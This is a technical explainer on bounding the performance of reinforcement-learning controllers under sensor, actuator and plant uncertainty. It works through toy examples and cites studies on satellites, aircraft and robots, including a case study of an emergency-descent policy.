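# Robustness testing of reinforcement-learning controllers: performance bounds under input, environment and actuator uncertainty

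## What does it mean to bound the performance of a learned controller?

Robustness testing of a reinforcement-learning controller examines how well or how badly the controller can perform when the machine it steers, or the machine's environment, differs from what the designers assumed. Reinforcement learning produces the controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a numerical reward for good behavior. Developers then tend to judge the controller by its average score in that same simulator. A performance bound is a stronger statement that performance will not fall below, or will not exceed, a given value under stated assumptions.

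### The control loop and the score

The European Space Agency's introduction *Control Systems* describes the standard closed loop. Sensors measure the output, such as the direction in which a satellite points, and send the data to a computer, which continually adjusts the input through actuators to keep the error small. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant. In a learned controller, the computer runs a policy, which is a trained rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into commands.

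*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. Once a second, a gyroscope measures how fast the satellite is turning, and software adds up those rates to estimate how far it is from the target orientation. A neural network takes in 39 numbers, including the orientation error, the wheel speeds and the previous command, and outputs a torque command for each of three reaction wheels. A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel, and when it speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. The satellite moves, and the loop repeats. According to AlphaGalileo's *World Premiere in Space*, the network turned the satellite to a specified orientation in orbit on 30 October 2025.

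The team, based at the University of Würzburg, had trained this policy entirely on the ground. The policy issued commands to a simulated satellite, a reward function scored what followed, and the learning algorithm adjusted the network so that commands with better consequences became more likely. One complete run, from an initial state to the end of the task, is a rollout, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, a review of 203 application papers, write the usual objective as the expected return:

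J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. E is the average over the starting states and random events that the simulator generates. J(π) therefore measures a policy's performance in one simulated environment. Two policies with the same J may behave very differently once a wheel sticks or a sensor drifts.

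Raz, Nolan and colleagues give an example from aviation in *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*. A policy commands an angle of attack α, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A separate flight control system then moves the control surfaces until the actual angle is within α ± µ, where µ, the actuator tolerance, is the largest allowed difference from the commanded angle.

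Such variations can also be included in training. This is called domain randomization, and it requires the policy to learn to control many versions of the plant. Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's moments of inertia, its resistance to turning about each axis, by ±15% during training. Raz and colleagues also recommend including known variations as far as possible, but they add that training converges less well as the number of uncertain factors grows, and that someone must still establish the performance envelope of the resulting policy.

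To bound a controller's performance, it helps to treat the uncertain quantities as an explicit variable instead of averaging over them. Let w stand for all of them together (actuator error, inertia, sensor bias and the like), and let J(π, w) be the performance of policy π when they take the value w. In the nominal condition, every entry of w has its expected value. The uncertainty set W contains all the values of w that a test or proof allows. J can be the return, a success rate, a tracking error or a time to finish. If chance still affects performance after w is fixed, as it does with sensor noise, J(π, w) is a summary over many rollouts, typically their mean.

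### Four claims about one policy

A plant whose state is a single number is enough to show what one can claim about J(π, w). Let x be the error that the controller should remove. At each step the next error is

x′ = 1.2x + bu

where u is the command and b is the actuator gain, the strength with which a command acts on the plant. With no command the error grows by 20% a step. The controller is u = −1.2x, which at the nominal gain b = 1 cancels the error in one step. This linear rule stands in for a neural network, and its merit is that the answers come out by hand.

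Suppose that b can lie anywhere in W = [0.8, 1.2], that x starts at 1, and that the cost is the sum of x² over all steps, the start included. Putting the controller into the plant gives x′ = 1.2(1 − b)x. Call the factor a = 1.2(1 − b). The errors are then 1, a, a², a³ and so on, and the cost is

1 + a² + a⁴ + … = 1/(1 − a²)

The cost is 1 at b = 1 and rises on both sides to a maximum of 1/(1 − 0.0576) = 1.061 at the two ends of the set, where a is 0.24 or −0.24. Higher cost means worse performance, so an upper bound on cost is a lower bound on performance.

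Four different claims about this controller are all true:

| Claim | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| For every gain in W, the cost is at most | a set | 1.061 |
| For 90% of gains, the cost is at most | a probability distribution, here uniform over W | 1.049 |
| On average, the cost is | the same distribution | 1.020 |
| For the gains tried, the cost is at most | three tests, at b = 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 | 1.015 |

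The figures are close in this toy example, but they can differ widely for a neural network controlling a nonlinear plant. A reader who mistakes one kind of claim for another could then badly misjudge the controller's performance.

A claim about only the tested values needs no theory, but it does not cover values between or beyond them. More generally, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that the conclusions of simulation-based testing depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover the real ones.

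Most people report averages. *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) reports that its policy achieves capture in 78.7 ± 21.1% of simulated episodes. A conventional linear controller captured every time, but breached operational limits at about three times the rate. The policy's average capture rate does not show whether its failures are spread thinly over all starting conditions or concentrated in a small region where it nearly always misses, a difference that matters greatly to an operator. Similarly, Lu and colleagues point out that a safety constraint on the expected total of some cost does not by itself prevent a violation in any single run.

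For claims about "most" cases, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats the cost of a rollout as a random number and uses its value-at-risk, which is the smallest cost that at least a chosen share of rollouts stay at or below. For a share of 90%, that is the 1.049 in the table. This value does not show how high the cost gets in the remaining tenth. The conditional value-at-risk, which the paper also bounds, is the mean cost within that worst tenth, here about 1.055. Unlike a mean, a quantile such as the value-at-risk can be bounded from samples without already knowing a limit on the cost. A mean requires such a limit because a very costly rollout, too rare to appear in the sample, can move the mean arbitrarily far.

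Vincent and colleagues' bounds hold at a confidence level the user chooses, for any policy and any simulator, however complicated. The bounds assume that the rollouts are independent draws from one distribution and that the simulator matches the real system exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption will ever hold exactly, since there is always some sim-to-real gap.

A claim about every value in W needs no probabilities. The lowest performance over the set is the worst-case performance, and a lower bound on it holds for every value in W. Most people mean this kind of bound when they ask for a guarantee, but it is less common in practice than talk of guarantees suggests. Lu and colleagues review decision models and their spacecraft uses, and they list optimizing the worst case over a set of plant models only as a potential use, while constraints on average cost already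 have several applications.

The weak point of a worst-case bound is the choice of W. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that for some problems an engineer can find a worst-case solution only by assuming a set that leaves out feasible cases, and that the risk from those cases can exceed the small risk that a probabilistic design accepts openly. In the toy example, if the actuator degrades until b = 1/6, then a = 1, the error never shrinks and the cost is infinite. The bound of 1.061 is still correct, because 1/6 is not in [0.8, 1.2]. This is a good reason not to assume that W covers everything that can happen, but a weaker reason to prefer a probabilistic design, since somebody has to guess the distribution too, and that guess can leave out the broken actuator just as easily.

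### Two meanings of "upper bound"

For Raz and colleagues, the purpose of robustness testing is to quantify upper and lower bounds on performance. Their upper bound is the best performance a given policy achieves as the uncertain quantities vary. Elsewhere in the literature, "upper bound" means a limit that no controller can exceed, whatever its form and however much computation went into its training.

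In the toy example, the controller's lowest cost is 1, at b = 1. This is also the lowest cost any controller could achieve, because the initial error contributes 1 before any command takes effect. A weaker rule, u = −0.5x, has a factor of 1.2 − 0.5b, which runs from 0.6 to 0.8 over the set, so its cost runs from 1.56 to 2.78. The limit for controllers in general is still 1, so a better controller could improve on this rule's lowest cost of 1.56.

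*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) uses the information a robot's sensors supply to compute a ceiling on the average reward any controller can earn. In one example, a robot must reach a goal within five steps without falling into lava. The reward for each step is 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 anywhere else. The robot's sensor reports a random position, so it provides no information. A fixed sequence of moves (left, right, right) reaches the goal from every starting point and earns 3.425 on average, compared with a proved ceiling of 3.5.

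With that sensor, no policy can beat the blind sequence by more than 0.075 on average over starting points. Reaching an average of 4 would require a better sensor, because a larger network is subject to the same limit. Individual runs can exceed the limit. For example, a robot that starts at the goal, which it cannot leave, earns the full 5.

A test report whose "upper bound" applies to only one policy cannot support this kind of conclusion. The bound describes how the tested controller performs under conditions favorable to it, and a different controller may do better under the same conditions.

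### The worst case from both sides

For the toy plant, algebra gives the worst case exactly. It can seldom do so for a real network. Arora and colleagues' docking policy, for example, has 75,273 parameters, while the toy controller has one. Testing and proof can still approximate the worst case, but testing can underestimate its severity and proof can overestimate it.

Tests at b = 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 give costs of 1.015, 1 and 1.015. Since an actual gain produces the cost of 1.015, the worst case is at least that bad, and in this example it is worse. The highest cost found in testing is therefore an optimistic estimate of the worst case, which further tests can raise but not lower.

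A proof starts from some fact about the whole set. Suppose a rough calculation establishes that |1.2 − 1.2b| ≤ 0.3 for every b in W. That is true, if loose, since the exact maximum is 0.24. Each step then leaves at most 0.3 of the previous error, x² shrinks to at most 0.09 of its previous value, and the cost is at most

1 + 0.09 + 0.09² + … = 1/0.91 = 1.099

No gain in the set does worse than this, and as it happens none does this badly. The estimate is pessimistic, and the true value lies between the two:

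1.015 (worst found) ≤ 1.061 (true worst) ≤ 1.099 (proved limit)

How much this helps depends on the requirement. If the specification allows a cost of 1.10, the proof shows that the controller passes. If it allows only 1.01, the test at b = 0.9 shows that the controller fails. Neither result decides the matter for a limit of 1.05 or 1.08 (the controller in fact fails at 1.05 and passes at 1.08). An engineer can narrow this gap from either side. Sharpening the estimate from 0.3 to 0.25 lowers the proved upper bound to 1.067. Adding a test at b = 0.8 raises the highest cost found to 1.061, which is the true worst-case cost, although the engineer couldn't tell that from the test results.

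According to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, a "safe" result can be trusted when a method over-approximates everything the system can do, and an "unsafe" result can be trusted when it simulates individual runs. An "unsafe" result from over-approximation may be a false alarm, while a "safe" result from simulation may only mean that the runs tested happened to miss a failure.

Control engineers have used this kind of bracket for decades. For linear systems, the standard measure of tolerance to uncertainty is the structured singular value, which reflects how small a disturbance of a given form can make the loop unstable. *dkpy* (2025), which presents a software package for robust control, notes that this value cannot in general be computed directly, so engineers use upper and lower bounds instead. *A novel iterative method to approximate structured singular values* (2016)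 explains that the upper bound can guarantee stability, while the lower bound can demonstrate instability and often comes with the disturbance that causes it, so the designer can see what to fix. *Worst-Case Pointing Performance Analysis for Large Flexible Spacecraft* (2021) applies the same approach to a performance measure, the largest standard deviation of a spacecraft's response over a range of parameters. It gets the upper bound from an optimization and the lower bound from a specific bad setting of the parameters.

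Even a proof can involve some sampling. The stability condition in *dkpy* has to hold at every frequency, but in practice engineers evaluate it on a grid of frequencies. Strictly speaking, this part of the proof then covers only the frequencies they tried.

Proving bounds for neural networks requires special software. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a tool that computes bounds over a whole region of inputs, then splits the region into smaller pieces and discards those it has settled. This is like replacing the 0.3 above with tighter figures for parts of the gain range. *CROP* (2021) finds both ends of the bracket for policies that play video games. It computes lower bounds on the total reward when an attacker perturbs the policy's inputs, with separate bounds for the expected value, a percentile and the absolute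 minimum, and then runs real attacks to see how close the reward comes to them. Each setting of the method can certify perturbations only up to a certain size.

Search can sometimes supply a pessimistic bound as well as an optimistic one, but only under an extra condition. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) looks for the scenario in which a network traffic controller falls furthest short of achievable performance. It proves that the scenario found is close to the worst one, provided that the search came within a known distance of the optimum and the benchmark for achievable performance is accurate to a known degree. How close depends on the sum of these two errors. The paper does not claim that any particular learning algorithm meets the condition on the search. If that condition fails, a bad scenario shows only that the worst case is at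 least that bad.

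## What is uncertain about a trained controller and its surroundings?

Every bound on J(π, w) depends on which quantities the engineer includes in w. A quantity left out keeps its nominal value in every test and proof, so the bound holds only while the real quantity stays at that value too. Robustness testing therefore begins with a list of the quantities that could differ from their nominal values.

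Raz and colleagues separate the designer's choices from the conditions in which the finished controller operates. The designer chooses the learning algorithm's settings and the reward function, which determine the policy π. Other choices would produce another policy with its own bounds. In use, π stays fixed while w varies, where w covers the starting conditions, the physical properties of the plant, outside forces, and errors in the sensors and actuators.

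Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, show where these uncertainties enter the control loop:

1. The plant is in state s, and the sensors report a possibly altered version of s.
2. The policy computes a command from that report.
3. The actuators carry out a possibly altered version of the command.
4. The plant moves on from the true s, under dynamics that may differ from the simulator's.

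Their framework also includes errors in the reward signal. These errors concern the designer, because a policy that has stopped learning no longer receives a reward.

### Starting conditions and surroundings

An engineer can vary the starting state by adding an offset to its nominal value. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to balance a 5-tonne construction loader and a 100 kg electric robot on two wheels. In simulation, the electric robot started each run within 20° of its balance angle.

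The plant's properties and outside forces enter through the equation of motion:

next state = f(state, command, θ) + d

Here θ holds parameters such as mass and friction, which usually stay constant during a rollout, and d is the effect of outside forces, which can change from moment to moment. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), the two-legged robot Bolt learned to walk in simulation with ground friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.5 and masses from 80% to 120% of nominal. For a drone in wind, d is the change in velocity that a gust causes in one step. Lorentz and colleagues pushed the simulated loader at its center of mass with a random force of up to 1,000 newtons, redrawn every three seconds.

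Whether an uncertainty belongs in θ or d is partly a matter of convention. In the toy plant x′ = 1.2x + bu, raising the error's growth from 20% to 30% a step has the same effect as adding an outside push of 0.1x. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) make a similar comparison between a heavier robot and one that an opponent pushes against in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. An engineer who counts the same uncertainty in both θ and d will test for harsher conditions than intended.

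### Sensors

A simple model of a sensor is

reading = true value + β + n

The bias β carries over from one reading to the next, while the noise n is drawn at random for each reading. For the loader's tilt, Lorentz and colleagues drew n from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, about 0.6°. A badly calibrated gyroscope has a bias. InnoCube's software adds up the gyroscope's readings, so a bias of 0.01° per second would put the orientation estimate off by 0.6° after a minute, unless another sensor corrected it.

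Readings can also go missing. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) simulates a dropped reading as a zero and a stuck sensor as one that repeats an old value. Zero is an awkward substitute because it is often a meaningful reading. In the toy plant, zero means no error remains, so the controller does nothing and the error grows by 20%.

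### A false reading and a real change

Giving the policy a false altitude reading is a different test from changing the aircraft's actual altitude. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model false readings. The policy acts on an altered observation ν(s), which must lie in a set B(s) of allowed readings around the true state s, while the plant evolves from s itself. In their example, a small GPS error makes a car steer into a wall. The error affects the car only through the steering command. A change in mass or length needs a different model because it alters how the plant responds to every command.

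The toy plant shows how the effects on performance differ. With the controller u = −1.2x, gain b = 1 and a starting point of x = 1, the sum of squared errors is 1.

- If the true error is 1.5 and the sensor reports it correctly, the controller removes it in one step. The cost is 1.5² = 2.25.
- If the true error is 1 but the first reading is 1.5, the command is too strong and the next error is −0.6. A correct reading then clears it, and the cost is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36.
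- If every reading is 0.5 too high, the error stays at −0.6 for good. Each step adds 0.36, and after four steps the cost has passed 2.25.

So a brief false reading does less harm here than a real change of the same size, and a lasting false reading does more. Raz and colleagues found something similar in a policy for emergency descents. It was more sensitive to the true starting altitude than to any other initial condition they varied, yet false altitude readings early in the descent made little difference. An aircraft that starts at 40 km instead of 30 km has 10 km more to descend and begins in thinner air. A false reading of 40 km changes neither the distance nor the air, and once it stops, only the effects of the wrong commands remain.

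In a simulator, the two tests can differ by a single line of code, which changes either the number passed to the network or the state passed to the physics. If a test report mentions only "altitude disturbances", the reader can't tell which test was run.

### Actuators

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, name noise, limited power and outright failure as reasons why an actuator may not do what the policy commands. Noise has the same form as in a sensor. The other common errors each have a simple model, where a is the command:

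| Error | What the plant receives | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | a + c | A control surface settles 1° above the commanded angle |
| Gain error | g × a | A worn motor delivers 80% of the commanded thrust |
| Saturation | a, cut off at ±a_max | A reaction wheel's motor reaches its maximum torque |
| Rate limit | a value at most r away from the previous one | A rudder can turn only so many degrees per second |
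| Delay | the command from k steps earlier | A hydraulic drive takes time to respond |
| Hard-over | +a_max or −a_max, whatever a is | A rudder runs to its stop and stays there |

Real faults often combine several of these. Lu and colleagues model a faulty spacecraft actuator as having both a loss of effectiveness, which is a gain error, and an added bias. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) imitates motor wear or low energy in a four-rotor robot by multiplying the thrust coefficients by 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 1.1. The robot loses thrust overall, and because the factors differ, it also tends to tilt.

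A hard-over is an actuator stuck at its limit. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each control surface with two numbers. The first is 0 if the surface works and 1 if it is stuck. The second is the angle at which it stuck, as a fraction of its limit, where −1 and 1 are hard-overs. A test may also need to specify when the fault occurs. In *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026), a simulated rudder sticks 1.5 seconds into the flight, when the aircraft is already maneuvering.

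Many actuators respond gradually, a behavior distinct from a pure delay or a strict rate limit. Engineers describe this with a time constant, the time an actuator needs to cover about 63% of a sudden change in command. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for reinforcement-learning research, uses a time constant of 0.12 seconds for its simulated motors.

Delay can arise at either end of the loop. As *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, a late observation gives the policy outdated information, while a late action postpones its control of the plant. For the toy controller the two are equivalent. One step of delay at either end turns the loop into

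x′ = 1.2x − 1.2 × (previous x)

The error now oscillates and grows by about 10% per step instead of vanishing in one step. The weaker rule u = −0.5x, which had the higher cost at every gain in the set, remains stable under the same delay. Adding one more entry to w can therefore reverse a ranking of controllers.

### Two models of uncertain action

An engineer can imagine an opponent who interferes with the commands, which avoids having to list faults one by one. Tessler and colleagues define two versions of this opponent, each with a single parameter α between 0 and 1 (not the angle of attack). Let a be the policy's command and ā the opponent's.

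- **Replacement:** at each step, the plant receives ā with probability α, and otherwise a.
- **Mixing:** at every step, the plant receives (1 − α)a + αā.

Both models score a policy by its expected return against the most damaging opponent.

Mixing is the same as adding a bounded perturbation α(ā − a) to the command. If commands run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.1, a command of 0 can become anything from −0.1 to 0.1, a command of 0.5 anything from 0.35 to 0.55, and a command of 1 anything from 0.8 to 1. The result never exceeds the actuator's limits. Unlike a tolerance of ±µ around the command, the error is lopsided except at a command of 0.

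Tessler and colleagues link replacement to abrupt events such as a sudden push, and mixing to a constant force or an error in the robot's mass. Replacement suits brief, intermittent actuator faults, such as a corrupted command or a momentary hard-over, while mixing suits errors that are always present but limited in size. With α at 0.1, an opponent that always plays 0 reduces the gain to 90%, and one that always plays another fixed value also adds a constant offset. A gain that is 10% too high fits the model only up to half of full command, because above that 1.1a exceeds 0.9a + 0.1, the largest output that mixing allows.

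A permanent hard-over fits neither model well. With replacement at α = 0.1, which Tessler and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the opponent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling five given steps in a row. The score is an average over such chances, so a long takeover barely affects it. Setting α to 1 would make the fault permanent, but the opponent would then control every actuator from the start, and no policy could counter it.

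Mixing with a small α also represents long delays poorly. The loader's wheel speed lags 0.24 seconds, or 12 control steps, behind the command, and its policy for swinging up onto two wheels switches between full speed backward and full speed forward. Just after a switch, the wheels are still following nearly the opposite of the current command, which is a larger error than a small α allows. Choosing one number saves the engineer from specifying an uncertainty set, but, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, the resulting models cannot represent every kind of worst case.

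### How long an error lasts

A disturbance that persists can have a very different effect from one of the same size that changes at every step. In the toy plant with the weaker rule u = −0.5x and b = 1, adding 0.1 to every command changes the loop to x′ = 0.7x + 0.1, and the error settles at 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. If a coin toss at each step determines whether 0.1 is added or subtracted, the disturbances partly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.1/√(1 − 0.49) = 0.14, less than half as much. To bring the error close to 0.33, the coin would have to land the same way about ten times in a row, and the chance of that in any given ten steps is 1 in 512.

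The random pushes on the loader show the same effect. A constant push of 1,000 newtons for three seconds would change the speed of a 5-tonne machine by 0.6 meters per second if no other force acted on it. If Lorentz and colleagues had drawn a new force at each of the 150 control steps in that time, the typical net push would have been smaller by a factor of about 12, the square root of 150.

A constant offset causes a larger error than a random one of the same size when the loop carries each error forward with the same sign, as it does with heavy or slow machines. A controller that overcorrects, such as u = −1.7x, instead turns each error into one of the opposite sign and half the size. A constant offset of 0.1 then leaves an error of only 0.07, while an offset of ±0.1 with its sign set by a coin flip at each step leaves a typical error of 0.12.

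A sampled test therefore needs to specify how long each error value lasts, as well as a range such as "actuator error up to ±0.1". Gu and colleagues let a disturbance change at every step, once per rollout or at intervals in between. For the electric robot, Lorentz and colleagues drew random motor torques that lasted from a few steps to several seconds. A worst-case proof is less affected by this problem. If it allows any error within ±0.1 at every step, it covers the constant offset and every sequence of coin flips.

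### Setting the ranges

A data sheet is often the easiest source of a range. For the electric robot, Lorentz and colleagues took the resolution, measuring limits and noise of the simulated sensors from the manufacturers' specifications. They weighed the loader on truck scales, and in training they varied the position of its center of mass by 2 mm horizontally and 2 cm vertically. For its inertia, they assumed that the cabin and wheels had uniform density and allowed ±10%, which is in effect a judgment about how wrong that assumption might be.

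When a quantity is hard to measure directly, engineers use system identification. They record how the real machine responds to known commands, then adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recording. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes this for a robot hand with 16 joints. The team measured the friction of one servo motor on a test bench and varied the main friction values by ±10% in training. They also sent the same wave of commands to the real hand and to a simulation without delays, to find the time shift that best aligned the two responses. Readings were 4.9 milliseconds old when the controller used them, and the actuators added 12.6 milliseconds. With both delays in the simulator, its joint angles typically differed from the real ones by 0.45°, compared with 1.14° without them.

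All 16 joints use the friction values from that one servo, so the ±10% also has to cover differences between servos, which a test of one servo cannot reveal. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) found that one set of identified values could serve several robots of the same model, but noted that wear and differing firmware may leave small gaps.

Identification can also go wrong when the recordings are too uniform. Suppose an engineer knows neither the growth factor g of the toy plant nor its gain b, and records it only while the controller u = −1.2x is running. The data then follow x′ = (g − 1.2b)x. If the error vanishes in one step, g = 1.2 with b = 1 fits the data exactly, and so does g = 0.96 with b = 0.8. Only data from commands that don't follow this rule can distinguish between the two pairs. Lorentz and colleagues drove the loader with steps, ramps and waves of many sizes, and collected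 107 minutes of data. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026), which fits 60 actuator and joint parameters of a humanoid robot, checks the result on movements not used in the fitting.

Such a check can also supply a range. A neural network simulates the loader's actuators by predicting wheel speed from past commands. On new data, 95% of its errors were below about 0.25 radians per second. An engineer could use that figure as the actuator tolerance, but a proof based on it would not cover the larger errors already seen on the real machine.

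There may be no recordings of rare faults, so an expert has to estimate values such as the "expected magnitude and time duration" that Raz and colleagues' inventory requires for hard-overs. Physical limits can help. A stuck rudder cannot be beyond its stops, so a range of −1 to 1 covers every possible angle. Training on a narrower range can lead to failures outside it. The loader's arm can be anywhere from 28° to 34° while the machine balances, but Lorentz and colleagues trained with angles from 29° to 31°. With the arm at 34°, the real machine tipped onto its bucket in 3 of 14 attempts.

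### What measurement can reduce

Uncertainty about a fixed quantity, such as a satellite's inertia, is called epistemic, and better measurements can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty remains however much anyone measures. Examples are the noise in the next sensor reading and the timing of the next gust of wind, although measurements can establish how large gusts tend to be.

An average success rate can hide whether failures come from noise that changes on every run or from unknown constants that stay fixed. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. Suppose instead that 15% of such robots have a miscalibrated heat sensor and burn the eggs every day, while the others never do. The success rate over all robots and mornings is still 85%. The manufacturer could now find the faulty robots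 with one test breakfast each, but no inspection would help in the first case. To separate the two sources of failure, a tester can fix the unknown constants, run many rollouts with fresh noise, and then repeat with other constants.

The two kinds of uncertainty also require different mathematics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) defines risk as uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are known, and ambiguity as uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. For risk, an engineer can use an average. For ambiguity, an engineer can take the worst average over a set of plausible distributions. In the coin-flip example, a fair coin gives an average error of zero. If the coin may favor one side by as much as 60 to 40, the average error can reach 0.07, because a biased coin adds a small constant offset to the noise.

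How an uncertainty is classified can depend on what the engineer can observe. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a controller usually has no measurement of motor wear or buildup in a pipe. Such hidden conditions can look like random noise, slow changes in the plant, or unexplained differences between robots. An added sensor or an estimate could turn part of that apparent randomness into a known quantity. For example, Lu and colleagues describe FaultNet, a neural network that estimates a spacecraft actuator's loss of effectiveness and its bias, then passes the estimates to the controller. In that case, w should include the estimation error as well as the fault.

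## What does a robustness test look like from start to finish?

After listing the uncertain quantities and their ranges, an engineer has to choose the test runs, carry them out and work out what conclusions the results support. In 2022 Raz and colleagues, from George Mason University, Purdue University and Sandia National Laboratories, did all of this for their emergency-descent policy. They also estimated which inputs drive its commands and compared its flight with the best trajectory that conventional optimization could find.

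### The vehicle and its training

The policy steers a simulated, unpowered passenger vehicle. The vehicle starts in level flight at an altitude of 30 km and a speed of 3 km per second, and must return to level flight at 3 km as quickly as possible. Once a second, the network receives the elapsed time, the altitude, the speed and the flight-path angle, which is the angle between the direction of travel and the horizontal. It then picks one of 11 angles of attack, from −20° to 20° in steps of 4°. The air pushes the vehicle up at positive angles and down at negative ones. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches 3 km with its flight-path angle within 5° of level.

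The reward depends on the elapsed time t in seconds, the flight-path angle γ in degrees, and the share H of the descent that remains, which is 1 at the start and 0 at 3 km:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each second before the end | −H |
| At the end of a successful run | 80(1 − t/50) + 20(1 − \|γ\|/5) |
| At the end of a failed run | −100H + 16(1 − t/50) + 4(1 − \|γ\|/5) |

At the end of a successful run, each second saved is worth 1.6 points and each degree closer to level is worth 4. By the end of training, the policy earned an average return of about 30. This average combines speed, level flight and success, so it does not show how often the vehicle arrived safely. For the robustness tests, Raz and colleagues mostly checked whether each run succeeded.

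The policy was trained for 500,000 runs, each with a different start. The starting altitude came from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 km and a standard deviation of 5 km. The standard deviations for starting speed and flight-path angle were 0.5 km per second and 2.5°.

### Choosing the starting conditions

Raz and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling to test the policy from other starting conditions. This method spreads a small number of runs evenly over the range of every factor. For example, suppose four runs vary two factors, altitude from 28 to 32 km and speed from 2.8 to 3.2 km per second, with all values in each range equally likely.

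1. Split each range into four equally likely intervals, one for each run.
2. Shuffle the speed intervals and match them with the altitude intervals, taken from lowest to highest.
3. Draw a random point inside each of the four cells that result.

If the shuffle puts the speed intervals in the order third, first, fourth, second, the runs fall in these cells:

| Speed (km/s) | 28–29 km | 29–30 km | 30–31 km | 31–32 km |
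|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1–3.2 | | | × | |
| 3.0–3.1 | × | | | |
| 2.9–3.0 | | | | × |
| 2.8–2.9 | | × | | |

Each row and column contains exactly one run. Four random draws would reach all four altitude intervals only about 9% of the time. A full grid would also reach them but would take 16 runs, or 64 with a third factor, while the Latin hypercube still takes four.

However, the four runs leave 12 of the 16 cells empty. An unlucky shuffle can pair the speeds and altitudes in ascending order, so that no run combines a high altitude with a low speed. The runs also depend on one another, because no two can share an interval of speed or altitude, and this makes confidence limits harder to calculate.

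Raz and colleagues specified a wider test distribution than they had used in training, with standard deviations of 8 km, 0.8 km per second and 5.33°. When a bell curve is divided into equally likely intervals, the intervals are narrow near the middle and wide at the ends. With 50 runs, one in each interval, every interval holds 2% of the probability, so one run always starts above 46.4 km and another below 13.6 km. A random set of 50 would miss the top interval 36% of the time.

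### Six tests

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| One starting value at a time, by up to ±40% | At ±30%, the vehicle coped with changes in speed and flight-path angle, but failed from high altitudes |
| Starting values from Latin hypercube samples, 50 runs for each size of variation | All runs succeeded up to a variation of 5% in altitude, 10% in flight-path angle and 20% in speed |
| A fixed wrong angle of attack for 5 seconds | The vehicle recovered if the fault began in the first 20 seconds, but failed if it began after 25 |
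| A random error in the angle of attack | Errors within ±2° had no effect on success; with errors within ±4°, a failure appeared after 1,000 runs |
| A false altitude reading for 10 seconds | No noticeable effect in the first 20 seconds if the false reading was less than double; failure between 20 and 40 seconds |
| False readings of 0.5 to 3 times the altitude, for 5 seconds at random times | Some runs failed |

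A 5% variation in altitude is 1.5 km either way, which is much narrower than the range the policy was trained on. Only about 24% of its training runs started between 28.5 and 31.5 km. Failures began to appear in tests outside that band, so training over a range of conditions did not make the policy reliable over the whole range. Even inside the band, 50 successes in 50 runs do not rule out a small failure rate. The 10% limit for flight-path angle is hard to use because the nominal angle is 0°, and 10% of that is still 0°. A usable limit would have to be in degrees.

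The faults in the angle of attack did the most damage near the end of the flight, when the vehicle has to pull out of its dive. The undisturbed flight lasts 35.5 seconds, so a five-second fault that begins at 25 seconds leaves only about five seconds to recover. In their 2021 slides, Raz and colleagues place the failures between 25 and 30 seconds and describe the harmless early faults as "moderate", so a more violent early fault might still make the flight fail. Neither account makes clear what happens when a fault begins between 20 and 25 seconds.

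### Is the tolerance 2° or 4°?

From the test with random errors, Raz and colleagues conclude that the tolerance of the angle-of-attack command is "within ±4°", but this is the range in which they saw a failure. If the tolerance is the largest error at which every run still succeeds, ±4° is too wide. The results support ±2° and don't show whether any value between the two would also qualify. An operator who accepts occasional failures might still choose ±4°, but would first need to know how many of the 1,000 runs failed.

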